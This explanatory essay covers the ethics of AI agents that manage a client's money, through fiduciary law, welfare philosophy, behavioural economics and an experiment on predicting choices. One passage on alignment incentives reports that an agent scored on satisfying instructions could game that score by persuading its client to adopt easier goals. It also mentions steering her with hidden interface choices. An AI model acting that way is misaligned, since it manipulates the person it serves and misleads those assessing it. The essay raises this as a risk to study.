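# The ethics of AI agents that manage a client's money: preferences, welfare and fiduciary duty

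## What a financial agent does and what a fiduciary owes

A financial agent is an AI system that makes financial decisions or takes financial actions for a person, with or without that person's approval of each step. It may choose investments, place trades, pay bills or buy goods. The person it acts for is the client, whom economists and lawyers call the principal. Much of the ethics of these agents concerns whether they should do what the client asks for, what the client would have chosen, or what is good for the client. Human advisers faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and the law answered part of it by making many advisers fiduciaries. A fiduciary is a person or firm legally required to act in another's best interest.

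A hypothetical client is 60, plans to retire at 67, and has $400,000 in savings, half of it in a broad share fund. She says she will take substantial risk, yet she sold her shares after each of the last two market falls. Any person or AI agent managing her money has to decide how to interpret that mismatch.

### From questionnaires to agents that trade

The simplest automated systems are robo-advisers, which work from a questionnaire. The client enters her age, savings, goals and attitude to loss. Software matches her answers to one of a few model portfolios, buys the funds, and trades to restore the target mix when markets shift it. The firm fixes the rules in advance, so the system behaves predictably, but it doesn't account for anything the form leaves out. If the form has no question about past sales, the software classifies our client as a bold investor.

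Chat assistants take in far more information. *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026) compared two such products, from Anthropic and OpenAI, that can both view a user's bank accounts. The large US broker Charles Schwab introduced its own assistant, Charley, in late September 2026. A client can ask an assistant with access to her accounts whether to sell her share fund and get an answer based on her actual balances, but she still has to place the order herself.

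Some agents also act, and among US brokers the trading app Robinhood gives them the most access. In May 2026 it announced that customers could connect AI agents from other companies to their accounts. Cohen (2026) reports in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* that these agents can trade shares and make credit card purchases without the customer approving each transaction. Robinhood (2026) reported that by September 29 over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for this purpose, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account per day, so most are presumably look-ups of prices and balances rather than trades. The number of accounts opened is a looser measure of trust than the amount of money customers hand over.

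On the same day Robinhood announced a version built into its own app. The customer names an agent, picks a model and puts money into a separate account. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. The agent can access only the money in that account. By default, the customer must approve each trade, but they can turn this requirement off. A planned feature called Loops would let an agent carry out a standing instruction around the clock. Despite the headline on Roberts's article, Robinhood's announcement described the in-app agents as "coming soon" to eligible US customers, and PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) still described them as a future product two days later.

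Other firms block outside agents. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, told advisers in October that the firm blocks agents that try to log in as clients, and that it might see a particular agent try 30 to 50 times a week. Cohen reported that JPMorgan Chase also blocks them and that Citigroup and Bank of America have imposed similar limits. These agents include Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and one from a company called Instinct. Wurster took the low counts as a sign that clients have little interest in handing over their credentials. He may be right, but clients who know that a broker blocks agents have little reason to send one.

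Schwab is testing a narrower approach. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a limited trial in which traders can connect one AI model through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that links AI applications to tools and data. Schwab controls the log-in, and the model cannot move client funds.

Separate accounts, approval buttons and bans on transfers limit what an agent can do, but they don't affect whether its trades are good for the client. If our client put $20,000 into an agent's account, she could lose most of it in trades she had approved one by one, even if every control worked as designed. Fiduciary law concerns the quality of the advice and the motive behind it.

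### The duties of care and loyalty

In the United States, the main statute is the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which does not define a fiduciary duty. The leading case is *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). A registered adviser had been buying shares for its own account shortly before recommending them to clients as long-term investments. When the recommendation pushed the price up, the adviser sold at a profit. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could obtain an injunction forcing the adviser to disclose the practice. The Court concluded that Congress had meant "to eliminate, or at least to expose," every conflict of interest that might incline an adviser, consciously or unconsciously, to give advice that was not disinterested.

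The word "unconsciously" in the Court's 1963 opinion is especially relevant to software. If a firm trained a model on its own sales material and the model came to favour the firm's funds, that would be the kind of bias the Court described, even if nobody intended it.

The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) sets out the regulator's reading of the law. It expressly covers robo-advisers, which owe their clients the same duty as any other adviser. That duty has two parts, care and loyalty, and both fall under a general obligation to act in the client's best interest at all times.

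The duty of care requires an adviser to act with competence, diligence and adequate knowledge of the client. The adviser must give advice in the client's best interest, seek the best execution of trades when it chooses the broker, and monitor the account as often as the client's interest requires within the agreed service. To advise a retail client, the adviser must at least make a reasonable inquiry into the client's financial situation, sophistication, investment experience and goals. A full financial plan would generally also need information about the client's income, debts, marital status, taxes and insurance. The adviser will usually have to update this information, and the SEC gives retirement as an example of an event that could call for a new inquiry.

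The adviser must also reasonably believe that its advice serves her, and the SEC expects it to consider whether she is able and willing to bear an investment's risk. Risk capacity is how much loss her age, income, wealth and needs allow, while risk tolerance is how much risk she is willing to take. Our client has said her tolerance is high but has twice acted as if it were low, and neither fact establishes how much loss she can bear.

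An adviser must also consider cost, as one factor among many. It need not recommend the cheapest product, and it does not meet its duty if it picks the cheapest without considering anything else. The duty also covers advice on which type of account to use and on whether she should move a retirement account to the adviser's own firm, a decision many people her age face.

The duty of loyalty is, roughly, the duty to put the client's interests before one's own and not to profit from hidden conflicts. The SEC had proposed requiring an adviser to put the client's interest "first". A securities industry group objected that this went beyond existing law, and the final text requires an adviser not to "subordinate" the client's interest to its own. To comply, the adviser must disclose all material facts about the relationship and either remove each conflict or disclose it fully enough for the client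 to give informed consent.

Negligence is enough to violate one of the Act's two main antifraud provisions, so the government need not prove intent and a court need not determine what a piece of software meant to do.

### What a client can and cannot sign away

Client and adviser can shape the fiduciary duty by agreement. If our client buys a single financial plan for a one-time fee, the adviser probably has no duty to monitor her account afterwards. She could also agree to quarterly reviews, or to exclude some kinds of investment. If she pays a yearly percentage of her assets for continuous management, the duty to advise and monitor is extensive. The adviser's obligations depend on the functions it has taken on, so a firm whose agent runs her whole portfolio owes her more than one whose agent answers a single question.

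The client cannot waive the duty itself. The SEC says three kinds of clause conflict with the Act however sophisticated the client is: a statement that the adviser will not act as a fiduciary, a blanket waiver of all conflicts, and a waiver of any specific obligation under the Act. It also says that a contract with a retail client can rarely, if ever, properly claim to free the adviser from liability that the client cannot waive, because such a clause is likely to mislead her into not using her rights. Drawing on the general law of agency, the SEC reasons that someone who signs a sweeping release cannot foresee how the other side might exploit it, whereas someone who consents to a particular transaction can at least see its risk.

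A client can therefore consent to a particular conflict, but the disclosure must be specific. For example, an adviser that already receives payments from a fund company cannot write that it "may" receive them. If the conflict is too complex to explain to a retail client, the adviser must remove it or reduce it until it can be explained. Valid consent stops the conflict from being a breach in itself, but the advice must still be in the client's best interest.

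These conditions are less strict than they appear. The adviser does not have to check that a client understood what she read, and she can consent implicitly, for instance by continuing to use the service. But the adviser may not rely on her consent if it knew, or should have known, that she did not understand. This exception rarely applies when the client is given a paper brochure. An agent that talks with her every day has much better evidence of what she understands, so it should be harder for the firm behind it to claim that it did not know.

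### Brokers, suitability and general chatbots

Many firms that people think of as advisers are brokers, which execute trades for customers. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Deciphering the SEC's Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* explains that brokers don't have to register as advisers if their advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business. They are instead subject to Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in June 2019. It requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending a securities transaction or strategy, and not to put its own interest ahead of the customer's.

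The wording is close to the fiduciary standard, and the main difference is when the duty applies. An adviser's duty lasts throughout the relationship, while a broker's applies when it makes a recommendation, and a broker that does not control the account has no general duty to monitor it. If shares fall by 30%, an adviser with a continuing mandate has to consider whether the client's holdings still suit her, but a broker that only carried out her orders does not have to contact her. Many firms are registered as both, and they must tell the client in which capacity they are acting.

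Suitability is less demanding than either standard. It requires that advice fit the client's goals, circumstances and willingness to take risk, and the SEC treats it as one component of the adviser's duty of care. Two funds that hold the same shares can both be suitable for our client even if one charges half a percentage point more, or $1,000 a year on her $200,000. An adviser that chose the more expensive fund because of what the fund paid the adviser would meet the suitability requirement but breach its duty of loyalty.

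A general chatbot may owe the client none of these duties. The Advisers Act applies to those in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, and whether a monthly subscription to an all-purpose assistant counts as payment for such advice is debatable. The SEC, writing before there were chatbots that read clients' bank accounts, also declined to settle how far the Act applies to "impersonal" advice, which does not purport to meet the needs of specific individuals. A chatbot's general explanation of bond funds looks impersonal, but an answer based on the client's own bank balance and retirement date does not, and products that read bank accounts are built to give such answers.

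A disclaimer in a chatbot's terms does not settle whether the company behind it owes clients a fiduciary duty. If the company is legally an investment adviser, the disclaimer has no force. The SEC's reading also covers advisers that are exempt from registration, so a company without a licence may still owe the duty. If the company is not an adviser, it had no duty under the Investment Advisers Act to disclaim. Much of what a financial agent does, such as paying a bill, clearing a card debt or choosing a washing machine, involves no securities. Contract and consumer law still apply to those tasks, but they seldom require anyone to act in the client's best interest.

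A similar gap arises when a client connects her own agent to a broker. The broker can argue that it only executed orders and recommended nothing. The model's supplier can argue that it sells a general tool, while the client may believe that one of them is looking after her.

### Her orders, her likely choices and her interests

Even where a fiduciary duty plainly applies, it does not settle what an engineer should build the agent to do. The agent could follow our client's orders, do what it predicts she would do herself given her record, or do what is best for her. The last option depends on what makes a life go well, which philosophers disagree about widely. The table compares the three options in four situations. Its last column assumes that holding half her savings in shares suits her needs, which an adviser could not know without also learning about her pension, debts and spending.

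| Situation | Her orders | Her likely choice | Her interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks for an identical share fund with a lower fee, and the switch is free | Switch | Switch | Switch |
| She asks to put all $400,000 into shares | Buy | Buy now, sell after the next fall | Probably stay near half |
| Shares fall 30%; her only instruction is to take substantial risk | Hold | Sell | Probably hold |
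| Shares fall 30% and she tells the agent to sell | Sell | Sell | Probably hold |

The agent's design makes no difference in the first case, or in much of everyday money management. The sums in the other rows are large. A 30% fall would cut her share fund by $60,000 to $140,000, and the fund would then have to rise by about 43% to recover. If she sells at the bottom and stays out, she misses any recovery that follows. If she had put everything into shares first, the same fall would have cost her $120,000, with seven years or less until she plans to stop earning.

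The last two rows differ only in whether the client has told the agent to sell. If she hasn't, her standing instruction and her interests both favour holding, and only a prediction of her behaviour favours selling. Once she gives the order, her words and her habits both favour selling, although holding is probably still in her interest. An agent that keeps holding then disobeys her order.

The legal standard leans towards the last column without quite endorsing it. The SEC asks for advice in the client's best interest "based on the client's objectives", and it borrows legal scholar Arthur Laby's idea that a fiduciary must "adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends". The client still chooses those ends. If she wants a secure retirement at 67, selling after every fall is a poor way to get it, and an adviser should tell her so. If she wants above all to stop lying awake over her savings,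 selling may serve her better than it appears to from the returns alone, and the mistake was to hold so many shares in the first place.

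## Choosing what the agent should serve: orders, preferences or interests

Philosophers give four main accounts of what makes a life go well. The agent's builder relies on one of them, even without considering them, because any rule for when the agent sells our client's shares assumes some view of what is good for her.

### Four accounts of welfare

The simplest account of well-being, and the one most economists work with, is that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, divides it into three premises: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, we have coherent and stable preferences, and those preferences guide our choices. The account may appeal to engineers too, because it is easier to work out what a client would choose than what is good for her. An agent built on it would sell when the client wanted to sell.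 But she also wants to retire at 67, and in calmer months she wanted to take substantial risk. The account needs a rule for choosing among conflicting wants, and following the latest one is a poor rule if she will want something else next month.

On a second view, the agent should serve only the preferences she would have if she knew the facts and thought clearly. The agent would then need to know why she wants to sell. If she believes that a broad fund that has lost 30% will probably lose the rest, she is mistaken and the agent should hold. If she understands the odds and would still rather have a smaller but stable sum, it should sell. This view is hard to apply because nobody can observe what she would want if she were fully informed.

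Hedonists think that only pleasure and the absence of suffering matter in themselves. An agent guided by hedonism would weigh the client's months of dread against the enjoyment a larger sum would add to her retirement. If her pension already covers her bills and she would hardly spend the extra money, selling could be better for her. Hedonism also gives the agent a reason to stop showing her the balance, which might spare her much misery, but a fiduciary could hardly defend it.

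On the fourth account, some things, such as health, friendship and independence, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Money matters only as a means to these, so the agent would ask whether selling the shares could leave her unable to pay for care at 85. If she would be secure either way, this account gives the agent little reason to prefer selling or keeping them. Many versions also count autonomy, or control over one's own life, among the goods. In that case, refusing her order harms her in one respect even if it makes her richer.

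A builder may not have to choose among the four. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that well-being does not consist in satisfying preferences, though preferences are often good evidence of it. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) sets out his view in detail. An agent could likewise treat the client's wish to sell as strong evidence about her welfare when she knows the facts and weak evidence when she doesn't.

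The client also cares about things other than her own welfare. If she wants to give her niece $20,000, the gift would satisfy that preference but might do nothing for her welfare. An agent that served only her welfare would resist the gift, and few clients would want such an agent.

### Deciding for people who cannot decide

Under the doctrine of substituted judgment, someone deciding for a person who cannot decide for themselves tries to choose as that person would have chosen. Courts first applied it to money. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), Lord Eldon, England's Lord Chancellor, accepted that a court could support a man's relatives from his estate after he had lost his reason, if he would probably have done so himself when of sound mind. American courts later extended the doctrine to medicine. In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the highest court in Massachusetts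 applied it to a 67-year-old man with leukaemia. He had never been able to make such decisions, so the judges had no record of relevant choices and had to imagine what he would have wanted.

Under the best-interests standard, the decision-maker asks what would be good for the person. England and Wales adopted it in the Mental Capacity Act 2005. The two standards overlap, because the Act requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. The Act's standard applies only to people who cannot understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or cannot communicate a decision. Under the Act, an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity.

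Substituted judgment seems to imply that an agent should sell for our client, since she has sold twice before. But Lord Eldon asked what the man would have done if of sound mind, which raises the question of which of her moods to consult. Infante and colleagues discuss a medical version of the problem, in which a physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave contradictory answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed fitting the answers with a statistical model that allows the patient to give extra weight to losses and to misjudge probabilities. They would then remove both effects and choose the treatment based on what remained.

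An agent using the same procedure would estimate how much more our client minds a loss than she values an equal gain, set that difference to zero, and probably hold her shares. Whether this decision still counts as her judgment depends on whether her dread of losses distorts her values or is part of them, and the model cannot show which is true.

The comparison with incapacity is limited because our client can decide for herself. A guardian's authority comes from a court and can continue over the ward's protests, but the agent's authority comes from the client, who can withdraw it. She can also answer questions, so predicting her answer is a poor substitute for asking her when the agent could easily do so.

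The comparison works better when she can't be reached. If she is on a long flight and her instructions don't cover what has happened, the agent is much like a physician whose patient will wake up tomorrow. Both should prefer a choice the person can reverse later. The comparison may also become closer as she ages. In English law, an ordinary power of attorney ends when the person who gave it loses capacity, while a lasting one continues. A family that wants an agent to keep running her accounts at 85 therefore needs a human with legal authority over the agent.

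Fiduciary law contains a related division. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish an obedience model of loyalty, in which the fiduciary follows directions, from a best-interests model, in which it uses more discretion. They favour the second for AI, arguing that instructions to a complex system are never complete and that the system's design can manipulate which instructions people give. One of their examples is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident. This is a good argument for filling gaps in instructions and making actions reversible, but a weaker one for refusing a clear order such as "sell the share fund", which leaves little to fill in.

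Benthall and Shekman also describe the prudent investor rule, which American trustees follow. On their reading, it reduces a beneficiary's interests to the best return for the risk taken. A trustee can then set aside non-monetary well-being and keep a company's shares even if a beneficiary objects to its politics. An engineer could easily program such a rule, but Benthall and Shekman acknowledge that such standards can hide real differences between people. The rule also suits a trust better than it suits our client, because she chooses her own purposes, while a trust's purposes are chosen by whoever set it up, often without the beneficiary having a say.

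### When a person's choices conflict

Economists who study such cases start from experiments like the one with coffee mugs that Infante and colleagues recount. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then named a price for selling it back. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which figure is the mistake. The plan our client made when she was calm conflicts in the same way with her decisions to sell when prices fall.

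Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, developed a way to judge welfare without deciding which of a person's conflicting choices is correct. They describe each choice by a set of options, X, and an "ancillary condition", d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that an adviser would not count as part of the outcome, such as the time of day or which option is the default. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose from X under d. Option x is unambiguously better than option y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles, so an adviser who follows it will not rank a above b, b above c and c above a.

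This criterion settles some of our client's decisions and leaves others open. If she always takes the cheaper of two identical funds, the agent can switch her to it. If she chooses to hold in calm months and to sell during falls, neither option is unambiguously better. The criterion can still guide the agent when her choices conflict. Suppose she would pay up to $500 a year for a guarantee against large losses when markets are calm, and up to $3,000 just after a fall. The guarantee is worth at least $500 to her and at most $3,000. The agent could buy the guarantee at $400 and turn it down at $4,000, but should ask her at $2,000.

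The range narrows if some of her choices shouldn't count. Bernheim's 2016 paper proposes a test based on the difference between direct and indirect judgments. Direct judgments are about what a person cares about for its own sake, and indirect judgments are about what will lead to it. In his example, a woman chooses a yellow box because she remembers that it holds bananas, which she likes more than the apples in the red box. The yellow box holds pears, which she likes less than apples, so her indirect judgment about which box to choose is mistaken. Bernheim would disregard choices that rest on errors of this kind and respect the rest. He argues that economists have found many mistaken indirect judgments but have never shown that a direct one was mistaken.

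The test doesn't settle every case, because a person's informed choices can also differ over time. Bernheim and Rangel consider someone who picks one option a day ahead and the opposite option when the moment comes. Some economists trust the earlier choice because temptation had not yet set in, while others trust the later one because people fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. Similarly, our client may have learned what losing $60,000 feels like only when it happened, in which case her calm answers on a questionnaire are the less informed ones.

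The framework also gives no weight to a client's wish to make decisions herself, which is a limitation when the question is whether to delegate them. Bernheim and Rangel leave the circumstances of choosing out of the description of the options. This assumption is practical, because otherwise "shares chosen by her" and "shares chosen by a planner" would be different options, and her past choices would offer the planner no guidance. But some clients would accept a somewhat worse result in order to decide for themselves, and an agent that takes over can't learn this from their past trades.

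### Nudges and the search for a rational inner self

In the best-known example from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent, and the director has to put something at the front. Since the layout will influence customers anyway, Thaler and Sunstein think the director should choose the one that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves". They call such an arrangement a nudge if it leaves every option open. Their guide to what people would judge best is what people would decide with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

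A financial agent faces the cafeteria director's problem every time it shows a client her balance, because it has to choose what she sees first. After her balance falls, it can lead with the day's loss or with her progress towards retirement at 67, and both figures are true. If Thaler and Sunstein are right, the agent should choose the display that leads her to the decision she would make with perfect reasoning and self-control.

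Infante and colleagues doubt that such a decision always exists. They argue that this approach treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, so that an economist only has to correct for the faults to recover the person's true preferences. They imagine Joe, whose choice between cake and fruit depends on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits of intelligence, memory or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what cake would do for his pleasure and what fruit would do for his health. If those facts don't settle which matters more, his choice can depend on the display as much as Joe's does, without any error in his reasoning.

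Hausman replied that we can often tell what matters most to a person without imagining a second person inside. If Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets eating sweets, he prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had brought too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which setting shows his true self doesn't help, since his answer may also depend on where he is when asked. Our client may regret a sale once the market has recovered and regret holding while the market falls, so an agent that counts only the first regret is already favouring one of the client's views over the other.

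*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defence, based on the distinction between procedural rationality (how someone reasons) and structural rationality (whether her attitudes fit together). On the structural account, an economist can describe a person's corrected preferences without supposing that a perfect reasoner inside her produced them. Suppose our client intends to retire at 67, believes that selling her shares would make that impossible, and still intends to sell. Her attitudes clash, and we can see this without any theory of her inner self. But she could restore coherence either by keeping the shares or by selling them and retiring at 69, so the agent can't choose between these options on grounds of coherence alone.

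Bernheim largely agrees with the critics about true preferences. He thinks people weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the result can vary with context. His framework therefore doesn't depend on a hidden rational self, though it leaves some questions unanswered. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) responds to Sugden's later work, which would judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. That proposal would support giving our client good options and letting her choose, but it is less useful to an agent she has hired to make those choices for her.

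The critics are most convincing where a person's aims conflict. They accept that someone who pays a higher tariff for identical electricity has made a mistake, and paying higher fees for an equivalent fund is a similar one. But if our client is torn between a larger retirement income and peace of mind, no calculation will reveal what she really wants. A careful agent should tell her that both choices are reasonable and let her decide.

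### Correcting means without replacing ends

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for her own good. Bernheim's distinction between direct judgments, which concern ends, and indirect judgments, which concern means, helps separate its milder forms from its more serious ones. Correcting a client who thinks she can sell today and buy back at the lowest price is a milder form, because she has misjudged the means to her own end and the correction helps her reach it. It is more serious for the agent to keep her in shares because it thinks a richer retirement is better, when she would rather have a smaller, steadier income, since the agent has then replaced her end with its own.

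Patience is a harder case. Suppose a client can spend $10,000 on a trip or invest it for seven years at 5% a year, which would give her about $14,100. If she discounts the future at 8% a year, the $14,100 is worth about $8,200 to her today, and she should take the trip. If she discounted it at 3%, it would be worth about $11,400, and she should invest. Benthall and Shekman suggest that an agent might learn what a client values and then recommend what the client would choose if she were more patient. They cite an argument that a fiduciary may have a duty to correct inconsistencies in how people treat the future.

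The correction is reasonable if she keeps making plans to save and wants help carrying them out. Without such evidence, the agent would be changing how much she values her present life relative to her later one. Bernheim accepts that addiction can justify overruling a short-sighted choice, because there is specific evidence about how addiction affects decisions. He objects to extending that reasoning to impatience in general, and wonders whether economists who do so are "successful workaholics believing that everyone else ought to be more like them". A builder who sets the same high level of patience for every client may likewise be imposing their own preferences.

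The agent's method of influence matters as well as its aim. Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch define autonomy as a person's control over her own evaluations and choices. They argue that nudges that exploit flaws in a person's thinking reduce that control, while rational persuasion does not. The agent could show our client what her last two sales cost her, or hide the sell button three menus down. Infante and colleagues object that this idea of control relies on the same inner rational self. Even so, the client could recognise a difference between the two methods, because she can examine and dispute the figures, whereas hiding the button works best if she doesn't notice.

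In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) proposes that conversational agents should be advisers, not moral authorities. They could refuse seriously harmful requests but still answer questions about legal products that carry risks, such as vapes. Erickson suggests considering how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it falls on the user alone. By these measures, selling a share fund is a modest risk that falls mostly on the client, while wiring her savings to a stranger is close to an emergency. How the agent should respond in each case is a separate question of procedure.

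### Whether preferences are the right target for AI

The arguments so far mostly concern human advisers and policymakers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. They observe that most alignment methods represent a person's values as a ranking of outcomes and then train a system to satisfy that ranking. They call this approach "preferentist" and argue that it fails for assistants that help someone with many parts of her life over a long period.

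One of their reasons is that people build preferences out of values and reasons. An agent that knows our client sold shares can infer little about what she will want in a new situation unless it also knows whether she sold out of fear or because she needed cash. People can also hold values so different in kind that they cannot rank two options. Giving each option a single score hides this, because two scores are always either equal or ranked.

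Preferences also change. When a client changes her mind because she has learned something, an agent can aim at what she would want once informed. But she may instead come to value different things after retiring or losing a spouse, without being any better informed than before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no neutral way to weigh her earlier preferences against her later ones in such cases.

Their most practical warning concerns incentives. Suppose an agent earns a reward R(s, c) for its results s under the client's current instruction c, and its training teaches it to maximise the total over time:

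U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

An agent scored on how well it carries out a client's instructions can raise its score by carrying them out well, or by persuading her to give instructions that are easier to satisfy. For example, it could persuade her to replace "get me to a comfortable retirement at 67" with "keep everything in cash", which is much easier to carry out reliably. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that developers who judge a system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express cannot tell whether it respects its users or has shaped what they want.

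Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align each system with standards suited to its role, rather than with preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For a narrow task such as buying groceries, a score that trades quality against cost may be good enough. Their ideal general assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person values. It helps her understand hard choices without pretending to know the answer. It puts her deeper values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, lets those values change, and respects other people.

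The proposal fits financial agents well, because fiduciary duty is already a standard for a role and requires more than satisfying the client's latest preference. But an agent that puts her values above a passing request still has to decide whether her wish to sell is a passing request or a sign that she values calm more than she had realised. Staying neutral is also harder for an agent with a mandate to trade, because if she is unreachable when the market falls, doing nothing is a decision to keep her shares.

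### Matching the standard to the delegation

Different tasks call for different standards. The case for obedience is strongest when the client has given a specific order and understands what it will do. Discretion makes more sense when she has set a goal and left the method to the agent. Predicting what she would choose is appropriate mainly when she cannot answer. The table assumes that she may change her instructions as long as she can make her own decisions, so a new order moves the case to the first row.

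| What she has delegated | What the agent should serve | After a 30% fall |
|---|---|---|
| One explicit order, such as selling the fund | Her order, after a check for factual mistakes | Explain the likely cost; sell if she confirms |
| A narrow task, such as finding the cheapest identical fund | Her preferences within that task | Keep comparing fees; leave her share of savings in the fund alone |
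| Management of all her savings towards goals she has set | Her goals, using its own judgment about means | Hold if her plan still works; tell her if it doesn't |
| A decision her instructions don't cover, while she is reachable | Her answer | Ask her |
| The same decision while she is out of reach | Substituted judgment, based on her informed choices | Take the course she can most easily reverse |
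| Her finances after she has lost the capacity to decide | Her best interests, with her known wishes as evidence | Refer the decision to the person with legal authority |

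## Finding out what the client wants

An agent can learn what a client wants by giving her a questionnaire, letting her write instructions, studying her past choices or asking follow-up questions. Questionnaires and instructions give her stated preferences (what she says she wants), while past choices give her revealed preferences (what her behaviour suggests she wants). Follow-up questions also give stated preferences, but the agent can use them to ask about whatever the other evidence leaves unclear.

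Our client's answer on the risk form conflicts with her trading record, and it isn't obvious which is the better evidence.

### Predicting choices from words and from earlier choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with past choices. They recruited American adults online and analysed the results of 267. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would face similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. Everyone then made 13 new choices. Each bonus depended on one randomly drawn decision, made either by the person or by an agent acting for them, so people had a reason to choose honestly and write clearly.

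For each person, Ellis and Huang set up two agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One saw only the first 13 choices, and the other saw only the written instructions. The agent with the choices correctly predicted 74% of the new decisions and the agent with the instructions predicted 71%, a small but statistically significant difference. An agent that knew nothing about the person got 65% right. A standard economic model of risk aversion, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75%, which suggests that the agent with the choices made good use of them.

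When Ellis and Huang showed the agent two choices between lotteries with similar average payouts, it predicted about as well as the agent with the written instructions. Two easy choices raised its accuracy only to 68%, because most people answer easy questions alike. A broker could therefore learn about as much from a new client's answers to two well-designed choices between gambles as from a paragraph in the client's own words, at least about how the client would choose among other gambles.

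The instructions did worse mainly because people left out useful information. Ellis and Huang had Claude read each person's 13 choices and write the instructions instead. An agent given only Claude's text predicted 73% of the new decisions, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the agent given the choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, and people's averaged 239. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, but GPT-5.4's instructions were no better than people's.

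The agent with choices had its largest advantage among people who treat certainty as special. Someone might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, yet prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so a person who weighs each prize by its probability would choose the same way both times. The economist Maurice Allais described inconsistencies of this type in 1953. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such inconsistencies per person. Each one lowered the accuracy of the agent with instructions by 4.1 points and that of the agent with choices by 2.6. Among people who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. One explanation is that more complicated attitudes to risk are harder for people to describe, but their choices reflect those attitudes automatically.

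People also couldn't tell which method suited them. The agent given their choices was more accurate for 46% of them, the agent given their instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang asked everyone to pick one of the two agents. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is statistically no better than chance. Asking our client whether the agent should rely on her instructions or her choices would therefore be a poor way to decide.

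If nobody decides how an agent should weigh a client's written instructions against her past choices, the weighting will depend on which model she uses. Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both kinds of evidence. When the two pointed to different choices, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A Robinhood customer choosing between an Anthropic and an OpenAI model may, without knowing it, also be choosing how much weight her instructions get relative to her trading history.

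### What the lottery experiment leaves open

The experiment took 27 minutes on average and the stakes were a few dollars, whereas our client is planning seven years ahead with most of what she owns. It was also unusually favourable to using past choices as a guide, since the agent used lottery choices to predict more lottery choices made minutes later. The score measures agreement with what people chose, whether or not it was good for them. Ellis and Huang leave for later work cases where a person's words and actions conflict, for example because she is impatient in the moment, and they note that her true preference may then be unclear. Our client is one of these cases, and even if an agent can predict her sales, that doesn't settle whether it should copy them.

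Over longer periods, people's choices in experiments are less reliable evidence of their risk preferences than what they say about their willingness to take risks. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. They estimated each measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error. Reliability was 0.61 for people's statements about their willingness to take risks, 0.25 for choice tasks, and 0.33 for choice tasks about investing. Reports of how often people do risky things in daily life averaged 0.60, but ranged from 0.18 to 0.91 depending on the activity. Different measures also agreed poorly with one another, so how willing a client seems to take risks may depend on which measure is used.

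These results are compatible with Ellis and Huang's, because a person's choices can predict her choices a few minutes later but only weakly predict next year's. Our client's sales also differ from laboratory choices because she made them with her own savings in a falling market, which is when the agent most needs to predict her choices. But she sold only twice, and the agent doesn't know why.

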